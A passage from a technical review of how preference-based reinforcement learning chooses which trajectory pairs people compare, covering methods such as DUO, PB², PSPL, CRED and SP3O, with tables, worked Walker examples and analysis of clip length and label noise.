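Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and T is the number of steps. DUO subtracts the buffer's average score from each trajectory's score, divides by the standard deviation and replaces negative results with zero. It then samples trajectories in proportion to these values. A trajectory two standard deviations above average is twice as likely to be chosen as one that is one standard deviation above, and a below-average trajectory is never chosen. An old trajectory can still be chosen if the current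 policy would probably have taken the same actions.

The score is summed over all the actions in a run, so hundreds of ordinary actions can outweigh the few unlikely ones that led the robot into a situation it now avoids. For example, a run in which the Walker fell early and then lay still might score well if the current policy would also keep still on the ground.

DUO cuts the sampled trajectories into segments, pairs them at random and uses three reward models to predict the probability that a rater would prefer the first segment in each pair. It drops any pair for which the three predictions are all above 50% or all below it, and ranks the rest by the difference between the highest and lowest prediction. For example, predictions of 20%, 50% and 90% give a score of 70 points, while predictions of 45%, 50% and 55% give 10. A pair with predictions of 55%, 80% and 95% is dropped because all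 three are above 50%, even though they span 40 points.

The last step removes near-duplicates from the batch. DUO represents each pair by the predicted difference in reward at every step, clusters the pairs by these differences, and sends the rater the pair nearest the centre of each cluster. The number of clusters depends on the batch, so the rater often gets fewer questions per session than planned, which spreads the labels over a longer part of training.

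Feng and colleagues tested DUO against PEBBLE, SURF, QPA and two other methods on seven simulated tasks, with five training runs each.

| Task | Label budget | Result for DUO |
|---|---|---|
| Walker walking | 200 | Highest final return |
| HalfCheetah-style robot running | 200 | Slightly behind QPA |
| Four-legged robot walking | 1,000 | Clearly highest, close to training on the true reward |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 10,000 | Clearly highest success rate |
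| Opening a drawer | 4,000 | Clearly highest success rate |
| Opening a window | 400 | Clearly highest success rate |
| Opening a door | 4,000 or 5,000 | Similar final success, faster learning |

The paper gives both figures for the door budget. DUO needed only about 2,760 labels on the door task, while the other methods used nearly all of their labels.

Some of DUO's advantage comes from asking for labels later. When Feng and colleagues spread the other methods' labels over a similar period on the four-legged robot, all of them improved, though DUO stayed ahead. Removing any one of DUO's three components, including likelihood sampling, made it worse. Likelihood sampling therefore helps within DUO, but these results don't show how much better it is than taking recent runs. QPA, which takes recent runs, did slightly better than DUO on the four-legged robot and the Walker when the teacher gave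 some wrong answers.

Feng and colleagues also had one person, already familiar with the task, train a four-legged robot to stand and wave its right hind leg. After 150 labels, the robot trained with DUO succeeded in all ten evaluations, while the one trained with PEBBLE could hardly stand up. This comparison involved only one user and did not include QPA.

Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset*, also sample pairs by their likelihood under the current policy. They warn that using only this method gives overly local guidance. The model overfits to the earliest labelled experience, and the estimated values become too high. The overestimation can reinforce itself, because a policy trained to maximise estimated value tends to choose actions whose value the critic overestimates.

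Their method, PoLiCER, uses the critic's outputs to decide on resets. It resets the reward model and its Q-function, but not the whole agent. A reset network can fit all the labels collected so far without starting from a fit to the early ones. Heo and colleagues report that PoLiCER consistently outperformed existing methods on locomotion and robotic manipulation tasks. A reset can correct a bad fit, but it adds no labels, so if people have only compared shuffles, the new reward model has no more evidence about hopping than the old one had.

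### When the current policy is stuck

If a policy is stuck in poor behaviour, like the Walker that learned to lunge, it yields only pairs of poor runs. Even accurate labels on those pairs may never show that much better behaviour is possible.

Hu and colleagues considered a version of this objection. They drew 20% or 50% of QPA's pairs from the whole replay buffer, so that people might come across better behaviour there, and performance on the locomotion tasks declined. They concluded that searching the buffer this way finds good segments only by chance and wastes labels. This is good evidence against using labels on old behaviour, but it hardly tests the objection, because a replay buffer contains only what the agent has already done, and in locomotion most of that is worse than what it does now.

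A small example separates the two issues. A robot starts at a fork, and entering the right passage takes five steps to the right in a row. A good run has a return of 3 through the left passage and 6 through the right. At first the robot steps left or right with equal probability, so about one run in 32 enters the right passage. After 64 runs, two have done so. A teacher labels two pairs from these runs, and by chance all four runs took the left passage. The policy learns to favour the left passage and now steps right only 10% of the time.

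The chance of five steps to the right in a row is now one in 100,000. If the teacher labels another 100 pairs from 200 new runs, the chance that any of those runs shows the right passage is 0.2%. The robot will instead learn from the labels to take the left passage more smoothly, which makes a step to the right even rarer. It will end up with half the return it could have had, even if every answer is correct.

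Now suppose the designer draws the 100 pairs at random from a buffer of 200 runs, including the two early runs through the right passage. The chance that at least one pair includes one of those two is about 87%. But the robot was untrained when it made them, and it may have stopped halfway with a return of only 2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater comparing such a run with a good run on the left prefers the left 73% of the time. Raters judge only the run they see, so this comparison may push the policy further from the right passage, even though a better-trained robot could get a higher return there.

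Hu and colleagues also point out that QPA's learning algorithm explores by itself, because it gives the policy a bonus for keeping its actions random. Removing the bonus hurt performance. Random variation in individual actions may be enough when a slightly longer stride is slightly better, but it helps much less at the fork, where the robot has to make five unlikely moves in a row before anything improves.

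*PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) showed this happening on another map. After four labels, QPA's reward model favoured the upper-left region, although the highest true reward was elsewhere. QPA was still stuck in the upper left after 20 labels. The paper's method, which trains several deliberately different policies, began with the same feedback and a similar reward model but found a way to the better region.

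Their comparison of QPA with PEBBLE at different budgets shows the trade-off between relevance and coverage more directly. Higher returns are better, including when they are negative.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE, older runs included | QPA, recent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map | 4 | −324 | −406 |
| Map | 6 | −156 | −285 |
| Map | 8 | −196 | −235 |
| Map | 10 | −165 | −112 |
| Maze | 8 | 33 | 31 |
| Maze | 12 | 81 | 64 |
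| Maze | 16 | 91 | 116 |
| Maze | 20 | 98 | 111 |

PEBBLE does better with the fewest labels in both tasks, and QPA overtakes it as the budget grows. Each entry covers only five training runs, with standard deviations as high as 165, so the exact crossover points are unreliable. The overall pattern still makes sense, because the first few labels determine the general kind of behaviour the policy learns and later labels refine it. It therefore seems sensible to draw the first pairs from a wide range of experience and later pairs mostly from recent runs, at least in tasks where a robot can choose between quite different routes.

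Two runs of the same policy often have similar returns, so people are also less reliable at comparing recent pairs. Tests with a perfect teacher don't show this weakness. When the teacher answered at random whenever two returns were within 10% of each other, QPA's return on the Walker was only about 400, compared with 350 for PEBBLE. The method of Driss and colleagues reached about 750, although it had done no better than QPA with a perfect teacher.

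Old runs and exact copies of current behaviour both leave out what the policy is about to try. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that reward models are reliable on trajectories like those already labelled but less reliable on unfamiliar ones that the policy reaches while exploring. Errors close to the current policy do the most direct harm because they misguide its next update. Their method explores thinly sampled regions near the policy and requests labels for a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar behaviour. On continuous control tasks, it made better use of labels than the methods they compared it with. At the fork, however, a method that stays near the current policy could still stay in the left passage.

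Theory also suggests that training can succeed from a poor starting policy. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) analyses language-model training in which each pair contains one response from the policy being trained and one from a separate sampling policy. Even if the sampling policy is poor, the trained policy can end up better than it by a constant amount. Repeating the procedure gradually improves the sampling policy too, and the number of rounds needed grows in proportion to the largest possible reward. Repeated rounds are needed because good and excellent responses both beat a poor one almost every time, so labels can barely distinguish them until the sampling policy improves. However, the guarantee is for an algorithm that explores deliberately and doesn't extend to one that only compares its own recent outputs.

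## Making the two trajectories differ in useful ways

Recent runs matter most for the policy's next update, but two of them are often nearly identical. Training makes actions with high predicted reward more likely, so runs differ mainly through the remaining randomness in single actions, most of which averages out over a run. Suppose a trained Walker moves 4 centimetres forward at each time step, with an independent random variation of 1 centimetre. Over 50 steps it covers about 2 metres, and two such segments typically differ by only 10 centimetres. If a metre is worth one unit of reward, a rater picks the better segment about 52% of the time. The rater's choice then provides less than a hundredth of the Fisher information about the value of a metre that the most informative difference in distance would provide.

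Driss and colleagues suggest two further causes. A single neural network may be unable to represent several distinct ways of doing a task, and heavy training on early experience may limit what it can represent later.

### Speed against smoothness

A large difference between two trajectories isn't enough if it's in the wrong direction. Suppose the Walker's reward depends on speed and smoothness, and people can clearly see a one-unit difference in either. The designer thinks two rewards are equally likely. One gives speed a weight of 3 and smoothness a weight of 1, and the other reverses the weights.

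| First clip compared with the second | P(first preferred) if speed matters more | P(first preferred) if smoothness matters more | Mutual information, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit faster and one unit smoother | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| One unit faster, equally smooth | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| One unit faster, one unit less smooth | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

The first pair differs most in quality, but both rewards predict the same answer, so the label gives no information about the trade-off. In the last pair, each trajectory is better on a different feature, and the answer gives nearly half a bit of information about which feature the rater values more.

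Pairs from a single policy probably tend to be of the first kind, because a stumble makes a run both slower and jerkier. To get the last kind, the designer needs a fast, jerky run and a slow, smooth one, but training a policy on one reward does not push it to produce both.

### Two policies from two plausible rewards

The most direct solution is to train one policy for each reward. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, do this with a method called PSPL, short for posterior sampling for preference learning. A *posterior* is the probability distribution over unknown quantities given the data so far. PSPL keeps one posterior for the reward weights and another for how the environment responds to actions. Each round has four steps:

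1. Draw two independent guesses of the reward and the environment from the posteriors.
2. Compute the best policy for each guess.
3. Run each policy once and ask the rater to compare the two trajectories.
4. Update both posteriors.

At the end, PSPL returns the best policy for the most probable reward and environment.

In the speed and smoothness example, the two draws differ half the time, and the rater then compares a fast Walker with a smooth one. The rest of the time, both runs come from the same policy and the label gives almost no information. After one informative answer, the designer's belief is 88:12 and the draws differ only 21% of the time. It is sensible for the draws to differ less often as the designer becomes more certain, but many of the later questions are wasted because PSPL does not redraw when the two draws match.

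The method can also start from labels collected earlier, even if the rater was not very good. It describes the rater's competence with two numbers: β, the rater's consistency in the Bradley–Terry model, and a measure of how close the rater's own idea of the reward is to the true one. Inconsistent answers average out over many labels, but a mistaken idea of the task biases every answer in the same direction. The second number is harder to estimate, and Agnihotri and colleagues say that data from a single environment can't really determine it.

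They prove a bound on the *simple regret*, the expected shortfall of the final policy compared with the best one. With S states, A actions, H steps per run and K comparisons, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most about

√(S²AH³ / K)

Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound, which also shrinks exponentially with the number of earlier labels if the rater is competent. The bound isn't much use for planning a budget, though, because with 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, it takes 200,000 comparisons to bring the expression down to 1, before counting any help from earlier labels. The published formula for the rater's error rate falls as the rater's knowledge gets worse, when it should rise, so its details deserve some caution. The proof assumes a finite number of states and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features.

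Computing exact posteriors is impractical on larger problems, so the tests used an approximation that refits the model for each guess after randomly dropping about a quarter of the new labels and 40% of the earlier ones. On two small standard problems, a swimmer in a current and the underpowered car, PSPL had lower regret than two older methods. One of those methods didn't use the earlier labels, which gave PSPL an advantage over it. PSPL still had lower regret when the researchers gave it the wrong competence values.

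They also applied PSPL to image generation, treating the 50 steps that turn noise into a picture as a trajectory. The final images scored higher than those of *dueling posterior sampling*, an older method that also draws two rewards from a posterior, and training took 3.7 hours, compared with 3.5 for the older method. But a program answered the new comparisons without error, and training ran for 100,000 rounds on each group of prompts, which is too many for human raters to judge.

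### A population that has to stay distinct

PSPL needs a good posterior to produce good contrasts. For neural reward models, researchers usually approximate the posterior with an ensemble, a set of networks trained on the same labels from different random starting points. Driss and colleagues gave each of several policies its own network from such an ensemble. On a simple map, the networks ended up predicting very similar rewards, and the policies' paths overlapped heavily. On the robot tasks, the method did about as well as QPA, which trains a single policy.

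Their own method, PB², trains three policies on one shared reward model. The first, called the anchor, maximises only the predicted reward r. The other two maximise

r(s, a) + c · log q(i | s)

where q(i | s) is the probability that a separate network, the *discriminator*, assigns to policy i when it sees state s. If the discriminator can't tell the three policies apart, q is 1/3 and the logarithm is −1.10. If it is 90% sure, the logarithm is −0.11. The second term is therefore a penalty for blending in, and c, which was 0.25 for the robots, sets its weight. It applies only while a policy's predicted return is at least 90% of the anchor's, so a policy can't earn credit for being distinctively bad.

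After each labelling session, the other two policies restart as copies of the anchor. PB² then switches off the diversity term for about 5,000 steps so that all three can adapt to the updated reward model.

The table compares final returns on the map and maze tasks from the previous section.

| Task | Labels | QPA | One reward model per policy | PB² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map | 4 | −406 | −320 | −211 |
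| Map | 10 | −112 | −116 | −127 |
| Maze | 8 | 31 | 30 | 19 |
| Maze | 20 | 111 | 107 | 146 |

PB² is far ahead on the map with 4 labels and slightly behind with 10. In the maze, it ranks last at the start and first at the end. Again, the small differences mean little. The ensemble also beat QPA on the map when labels were few, so it may be a little more useful than the robot tasks suggest.

The maze shows how a population helps. After 12 labels, one of the three policies had found a better route. Comparisons between that route and the other two policies' runs corrected the shared reward model, and by 16 labels all three policies were heading the same way.

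This method requires training two extra policies, each with its own experience. The number of labels also limits the size of the population. In one test on the Walker with about ten labels per session, three or four policies worked best. With only two, the policies ended up too alike, and adding a fifth didn't improve results further.

A larger worry is that the discriminator responds to any recognisable difference, including ones that raters don't care about. For example, one Walker could lean forward and another backward at the same speed. The 90% rule excludes poor behaviour but not these irrelevant differences. It may even encourage them, because the easiest way for a policy to become distinguishable is to change something that doesn't currently affect the predicted reward. Comparing such policies is sometimes valuable, because it can reveal a preference that raters haven't been asked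 about yet. If they have no preference, their answer will be random. Some direct update methods make pairs by randomly perturbing the policy's parameters, which carries the same risk.

### Changing the environment

Some environments don't force a trade-off, so no two sensible policies reveal one. On a flat floor, the Walker's fastest gait might also be its smoothest. Both rewards in the example would then lead to the same behaviour, and PSPL would show the rater two copies of it. On rough ground, going faster would mean a bumpier walk, so the two policies would behave differently.

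*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) searches for such environments automatically. In one of its tasks, a robot makes deliveries on a street map. If the shortest route is paved all the way, a customer who hates driving on grass and one who only wants a short trip would choose the same route. Turning part of that route into grass in the simulator makes them choose differently.

CRED runs two nested searches. The inner search takes a fixed environment and samples reward weights from the current posterior. It keeps the most dissimilar ones, computes the best trajectory for each, and returns the pair of trajectories with the highest mutual information. This avoids PSPL's problem of drawing the same reward twice. The outer search looks for the environment whose best pair is most informative. It uses *Bayesian optimisation*, which fits a statistical model to the environments tried so far and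 uses the model to pick the next one.

The experiments used ten simulated users with different tastes. The researchers measured how closely the learned reward correlated with the true one.

- In a moon-landing game where CRED could change the wind, the correlation reached 0.998.
- For a robot arm carrying coffee over a table where CRED could move the objects, it reached 0.979.
- On the street map, where CRED could change the road surfaces, it reached 0.906.

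A baseline that ran a policy trained for the posterior mean, with some random exploration, stalled at a correlation of about 0.6. Removing either of CRED's searches lowered the final correlation or slowed learning.

Choosing environments at random usually did worse too, except on the street map, where random runs in random environments were competitive with CRED. Those runs did not have to reach the destination, so they covered a wide variety of surfaces, which suits a simulated teacher that adds up features. A study with 25 people, who each answered six questions per task for each method, gave a different result.

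| Method | Median correlation, coffee task | Median correlation, street map | Ease of choosing, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 | 6.0 |
| Random runs in random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 | 4.5 |
| Policy for the average belief | 0.51 | 0.38 | 5.0 |

CRED's leads in accuracy were statistically significant, except in the comparison with random runs on the coffee task. People found the random runs harder to interpret, a problem that tests with simulated users could not reveal. However, the study measured how well people could convey a preference they were given, not their own. The researchers told them to avoid passing over electronics in one task and asphalt in the other, and chose the exact weights of the "true" reward themselves.

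CRED needs a simulator that the designer can alter and a lot of compute. Trying 20 environments with 10 sampled rewards each means solving 200 planning problems for a single question. This takes little compute on a street map but a great deal if each problem means training a Walker. Generating trajectories by randomised exploration and choosing pairs with an optimal-design method avoids the nested search, but the clips may be as hard to judge as CRED's random runs. CRED also assumes that a person's preferences are the same in the altered environment as in the real one, but someone may accept a bumpy walk over rubble and still dislike it on a pavement.

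### Redrawing one recorded moment

A designer without a simulator can alter the trajectory instead of the environment. *CHOP* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2026) started from recordings of robots moving among people, with each camera image paired with the path the robot took next. The researchers rotated that path left and right to make two alternatives. They made a third by drawing a longer or shorter path towards whichever side an annotator thought the robot should favour. Annotators then saw two paths drawn over the same image and picked the safer or more appropriate one.

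Four paths make six pairs, so 187,920 images yielded over 1.1 million comparisons. Two of the eight annotators judged each image, and they agreed about 79% of the time.

Rotating a path changes only where it leads and what obstacles are in the way. Its length, shape, speed and smoothness stay the same. Comparing a path with a rotated copy is therefore useful for teaching obstacle avoidance, because differences in length or shape can't affect the answer, but it can't reveal people's preferences about speed or smoothness.

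The researchers retrained three existing navigation networks using the comparisons and tested them against versions trained to copy the recorded paths. On held-out recordings, imitating the path that won the most comparisons reduced near-collisions by 50% on average, and training on a reward model fitted to the comparisons reduced them by 53%. In 45 runs per version on a real four-legged robot, the reward-model version reached the goal 56% of the time, compared with 20% for the copying version.

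These large gains don't show that this is a good way to make pairs, because the copying version used no human preferences and no version was trained on pairs generated another way. The number of labels is also over a thousand times the Walker's 700. Because nobody drove the alternative paths, the annotators had to guess from a still image whether an approaching pedestrian would step aside.

### Computing the trajectories directly

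The designer can also compute both trajectories from scratch, without policies or recordings. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) did this for a simulated self-driving car. The program searched over continuous trajectories that obeyed the car's dynamics. It looked for the pair whose answer would remove the most *volume*, meaning the largest share of the reward weights that were still plausible. For the Walker, such a program could adjust both sets of motor commands until one clip was a unit faster and the other a unit smoother.

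They proved a limit on the number of questions needed. In simulation, their method converged faster than methods that chose questions passively or didn't compute their own trajectories, and they also tested it with people. However, *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) later criticised volume removal because it sometimes chooses questions that are very hard to answer.

This kind of search needs a model of how the system moves. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, learned the model from random exploration. Their method, ReQueST, computes the trajectory τ that maximises

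J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J measures how useful a label on the trajectory would be, and p is the trajectory's probability under the learned model. A large λ keeps the trajectory realistic, and λ = 0 removes that constraint. ReQueST uses four versions of J in turn, which favour disagreement between reward models, high predicted reward, low predicted reward, and novelty. Trajectories with high predicted reward are useful because they reveal behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores as good. The simulated users rated single moments as good, neutral or unsafe, but Reddy and colleagues note that the same trajectories could be used in comparisons.

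In one test, an agent trained from one corner of a map and then had to start from the opposite corner, next to a trap. Methods that collected feedback only on real runs never covered the trap, and their agents fell into it 75% of the time. ReQueST's agent never fell in, because ReQueST had collected feedback on the trap without the agent visiting it. It did this using imagined single moves from the starting corner to arbitrary points on the map, some of them over a hundred times longer than the agent could make.

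An impossible jump is harmless when the user judges only where a dot lands. But in a car-racing game with images, unrestricted search produced incomprehensible clips even when λ was large. The researchers had to start each clip from a real recorded moment and let the learned model predict what followed. ReQueST then beat methods that used real runs, mainly because those runs seldom left the road. On the map, ReQueST lost its advantage when the agent was tested from the same corner it had trained in, and real runs did as well or better.

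A clip can also be clear but show a physically impossible motion. If an optimiser produces a clip of a Walker gliding forward without jolting, most people will prefer it to a real gait. People answer honestly, but the robot will never have to choose between those two motions because it can't perform the first.

### Features that always vary together

In the speed and smoothness example, the best question traded the two features against each other, but it would be a mistake to ask only questions of that kind. Suppose the faster clip in every pair is less smooth by the same amount that it is faster. Each label then depends only on the difference between the two weights, so the following rewards predict identical answers to every question.

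| Weight on speed | Weight on smoothness | P(faster, jerkier clip preferred) | P(faster, smoother clip preferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The last reward is higher for jerkier motion, even at the same speed. A policy trained on it would make the Walker shake whenever shaking didn't slow it down, and more labels on the same kind of pair would never correct this. The pair in which one clip is both faster and smoother was useless at the start, but it now separates the three rewards. The most useful contrast therefore depends on what earlier labels have not settled, and a designer who uses one kind of contrast throughout training will eventually stop learning from it.

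Reddy and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a runaway train. In everyday situations, someone who tries to harm as few people as possible may make the same choice as someone who refuses to divert the train towards anyone. We can tell which rule a person follows only from the rare case where there are a few people on the other track and more on the current one.

Confusing the weights of speed and smoothness does no harm if the two stay linked wherever the robot works. The error matters once they are no longer linked, for example when the Walker moves from rough ground to a flat floor or learns a gait that is both fast and smooth. Training is meant to produce such gaits, so the designer can't assume the link will last.

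## Choosing what the person compares: length, starting point and difficulty

Choosing a pair with a useful difference helps little if the rater can't see that difference. How the designer presents the pair affects how long people take to answer and how often they get it wrong. The same two runs can be easy or almost impossible to compare, depending on how much of them the rater sees and where each clip starts.

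### How much of a run to show

Comparing two whole runs lets a rater see the full outcome, but it takes a long time and yields only one label. In the time it takes to watch two 1,000-step runs, a rater could compare 20 pairs of 50-step clips. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) gives the example of self-driving cars, where people would struggle to compare drives that last for hours. A label on a whole run also doesn't show which part mattered.

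At the other extreme, the designer can show single moments. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that such comparisons can be easy to collect, for example when a rater compares two frames of a video game instead of two videos. But a still image of a Walker leaning forward could show the start of a stride or of a fall.

Length also determines the return gap. Suppose one Walker moves 1 centimetre further than another at every step, and a metre is worth one unit of reward. Over 50 steps, the faster Walker gains half a metre, and raters pick it 62% of the time. Over 1,000 steps, it gains 10 metres, and raters almost always pick it. A label provides the most information about the value of a metre when the gap is about 2.4 units of reward, which takes about 240 steps.

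If viewing time is the main limit, the best length in this example falls to about 150 steps, because shorter clips allow more questions per minute. Clips of 50 steps would give about half as much information for the same viewing time, and whole runs would give almost none. The best length depends on how much the two policies differ. People can tell a Walker that falls from one that shuffles within a second, but they may need much longer clips to tell apart two versions of a good gait.

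### What people judge in a clip

These calculations assume that people add up the reward inside each clip and ignore everything else. According to Assmus and colleagues, Knox and colleagues (2022) observed that people's preferences also depend on where a clip leaves the agent. Knox's group proposed that people judge *regret*, meaning how much worse the agent's actions were than the best ones available:

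regret = sum over the clip of [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

V\*(s) is the return the agent could expect from state s if it acted as well as possible from then on. Q\*(s, a) is what it could expect if it took action a first and acted as well as possible afterwards. The clip with less regret should usually win:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret of second − regret of first)))

Assmus and colleagues print this formula with the opposite sign, which would make people prefer the worse actions.

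They also object that people often don't know the best way to act, and so can't estimate regret. In their own model, people judge a clip by the reward inside it plus the return they expect if the policy they are watching continues. This only requires people to extrapolate from what they see. For example, a rater may prefer a robot that is approaching its goal to one that is moving away, even if both were equally far from it on average during the clip.

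A Walker example shows how much the three models can differ. Reward is distance in metres, nothing is random, and later rewards count in full. From a standstill, an ideal Walker could cover 10 metres. One Walker lunges 2 metres, then falls and can't get up, so its regret is 8. Another walks 1 metre and stays upright. It could still cover 8 more, for a total of 9, so its regret is 1, even though the current policy would cover only 4 of those 8 metres.

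| First clip compared with the second | P(first preferred), reward inside the clip only | The same, adding what the policy would do next | The same, judging regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunges 2 metres and falls, or walks 1 metre and stays upright | 0.73 | 0.05 | below 0.001 |
| Covers 3 metres from a running start, or 2 metres from a standstill | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

In the bottom row, both Walkers did as well as they could from their starting points and finished at the same speed with the same prospects, so a rater who judges by regret gives no credit for the running start.

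The choice of model matters because most reward models add up rewards inside the clip. If people prefer the upright Walker because of what will happen next, such a model can fit their answers only by assigning reward to something visible, such as posture. It may then reward every upright step, and a Walker that stands still could collect that reward indefinitely. Longer clips reduce the problem because people see the consequences of a lunge instead of imagining them.

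Assmus and colleagues tested their algorithm only with simulated teachers, so their results don't show which model describes people best. Instructions probably matter too, since people asked to compare only the distance covered may well ignore the fall.

### The same start or different starts

If both clips begin in the same state, neither Walker starts with an advantage, and any difference comes from their actions or from chance. This should make the comparison easier to interpret, whichever of the three models describes the rater. Wilson and colleagues used shared starts for their short trajectories. Comparisons in language-model training usually have a shared start too, since people compare two responses to the same prompt.

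Shared starts are harder to arrange for robots. A simulator can return the Walker to an exact state, but a physical robot usually can't, and stored runs rarely pass through the same state twice. Two short clips that start from the same state may also look alike because the robot has had little time to behave differently. If the starts can differ, the designer can pair any two stored clips and cover more situations, but some labels will reflect a lucky start instead of good actions.

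Many methods that update a policy without a reward model require both trajectories in a pair to have the same starting point, but SP3O does not. In one test, Assmus and colleagues trained a language model to be less toxic by splitting its responses into sentences and pairing the sentences at random, sometimes from the same response. This works for toxicity because a sentence can be offensive wherever it appears. It would work less well for a mathematical proof, where a line that looks correct may depend on an earlier mistake.

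### A bound on segment length

Longer clips leave less to the rater's imagination, but people can watch fewer of them. Assmus and colleagues turn this trade-off into a formula. They consider an estimate of the policy's expected return, averaged over randomly drawn segments, and prove that with probability at least 1 − δ its error is at most

(1 / (1 − γ)) · √(L · log(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) · ν

- L is the number of steps in each segment.
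- N is the total number of steps that raters watch before a policy update. A pair takes 2L steps, so they see N/(2L) pairs.
- γ is the discount factor. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so 1/(1 − γ) is the highest possible return.
- δ is the permitted probability that the error exceeds the bound, and log is the natural logarithm.
- ν is the most by which raters misjudge the return from the last step of a clip onwards.

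The first term comes from Hoeffding's inequality and grows with L because longer clips leave fewer pairs to average over. The second term shrinks with L because discounting gives less weight to whatever follows a longer clip.

Suppose γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05, N = 100,000 and ν = 10. The highest possible return is then 100, and raters can misjudge future return by up to 10, a tenth of that maximum.

| Segment length, L | Pairs | Error from having few pairs | Error from misjudging the future | Bound |
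|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 0.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| 20 | 2,500 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 11.0 |
| 130 | about 385 | 6.9 | 2.7 | 9.7 |
| 200 | 250 | 8.6 | 1.4 | 9.9 |

(Rounding explains why the row for 130 steps doesn't quite add up.)

The best length is around 130 steps, but the bound changes little over the whole range, and it is slightly lower for single steps than for clips of 20. The budget, N, matters much more. With N = 10,000, the formula gives single steps as the best length, with a bound of 11.9. With N = 1,000,000, the best length is about 290 steps, and the bound falls to 3.8.

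These lengths are only a rough guide, partly because the formula counts the steps people watch but not the time they spend deciding. If each decision takes two seconds regardless of clip length, 2,500 pairs of 20-step clips need 83 minutes of deciding, while 385 pairs of 130-step clips need 13. Counting this time would favour longer clips. The formula also assumes that raters report each segment's return with an error of at most ν, when in practice they only choose left or right. SP3O estimates the gap between two returns by showing the pair to many raters and converting the share who prefer each side, which adds errors that the bound leaves out.

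To test the trade-off, Assmus and colleagues trained the running robot HalfCheetah with segment lengths from 5 to 40 steps and six viewing budgets, from a sixteenth to twice their usual budget. They averaged the results over 4,000 random seeds. The best length increased steadily with the budget, as the formula predicts.

This is good evidence for the direction of the effect, but the conditions were far from those of human labelling. The usual budget was 90,000 steps per policy update, and 50 simulated raters answered every pair, so 20-step clips required 112,500 answers per update. The simulated raters also used what happened after each clip, which a person would have to guess. And because the experiment fixed the number of steps watched, shorter clips came with more labels. Longer clips would probably do better than they did here for a designer who pays for each label.

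### Mistakes on pairs that look alike

Some pairs remain hard to compare even at a good length. In *DAPPER* (2025), people compared robot behaviours against a known target and could say that they saw no difference, which they did for about 60% of the most similar pairs. When they picked a side, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of similarity, and always right once the behaviours differed enough. Letting people decline to answer therefore seems to prevent many errors, although a skipped question still takes time.

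Pairs chosen to be informative are often hard for people to compare. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) reports that people often saw no difference between the two trajectories in the pairs where several reward models disagreed most. The researchers added a skip option and showed more pairs chosen at random.

Most tests of noisy labels leave out this pattern and make every label equally likely to be wrong. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) compared such random errors with *feature-dependent noise*, where the chance of an error depends on what the two clips contain. A simulated teacher labelled the pairs, and the researchers then reversed 10% to 40% of the labels according to different rules.

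They first trained the robots with RIME, a method that filters out or reverses labels that are implausible under its reward model. The table shows final returns, averaged over five training runs, for some of the rules.

| Pairs most likely to get a wrong label | Walker, 10% / 30% wrong | HalfCheetah, 10% / 30% | Four-legged robot, 10% / 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any pair, at random | 848 / 363 | 652 / 473 | 575 / 313 |
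| Clips that are similar | 777 / 517 | 585 / 381 | 443 / 214 |
| Clips with very different torques | 905 / 625 | 642 / 440 | 568 / 216 |
| Clips with nearly equal predicted returns | 918 / 498 | 550 / 182 | 460 / 195 |
| Similar clips with nearly equal predicted returns | 762 / 369 | 562 / 295 | 326 / 156 |

Li and colleagues tested eight such rules on the three robots. With 10% of labels wrong, the structured errors led to lower returns than random errors in 20 of the 24 cases, and all four exceptions were on the Walker. Many of the differences are small relative to the standard deviations, which often exceed 100, but their direction is the same in every case for HalfCheetah and the four-legged robot.

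RIME probably performs poorly because it identifies wrong labels by checking whether they contradict its reward model's predictions. If the model gives each clip about a 50% chance of being preferred, neither answer strongly contradicts the prediction. Errors on clips with very different torques are sometimes easier to catch because they follow a pattern the filter can detect.

The researchers also tried three methods that don't filter labels: PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, a version of PEBBLE that encourages the robot to explore where its reward models' predictions differ. SURF often did worst, perhaps because the extra labels it creates multiply its errors. RUNE tended to be the most stable. RIME, which does filter labels, was not the best method in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on the Walker and 56% on the four-legged robot. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that filtering often doesn't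 help. But if four methods were equally good, each would fail to come first 75% of the time, so RIME's results on the last two robots are fairly good.

Errors on similar clips can also be nearly harmless. In one experiment, vision-language models labelled pairs of images from CartPole, a task in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. The smallest model was wrong 46% of the time, but mostly on images that looked alike. An agent trained on its labels reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for an agent trained on labels with the same share of random errors. The small model still got most of the clearly different pairs right, and those matter most for learning the task.

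The same models did badly on a harder task in which a robot arm moves a ball into a goal. The goal sometimes hid the ball, so two images could look almost the same even though one was much better. The overall error rate doesn't distinguish errors caused by a hidden detail, which can badly distort the reward model, from errors on nearly equal clips, which do little harm.

No people took part in this study, so it shows what certain patterns of error would do and not how often people produce them.

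### Choosing clips with visible motion

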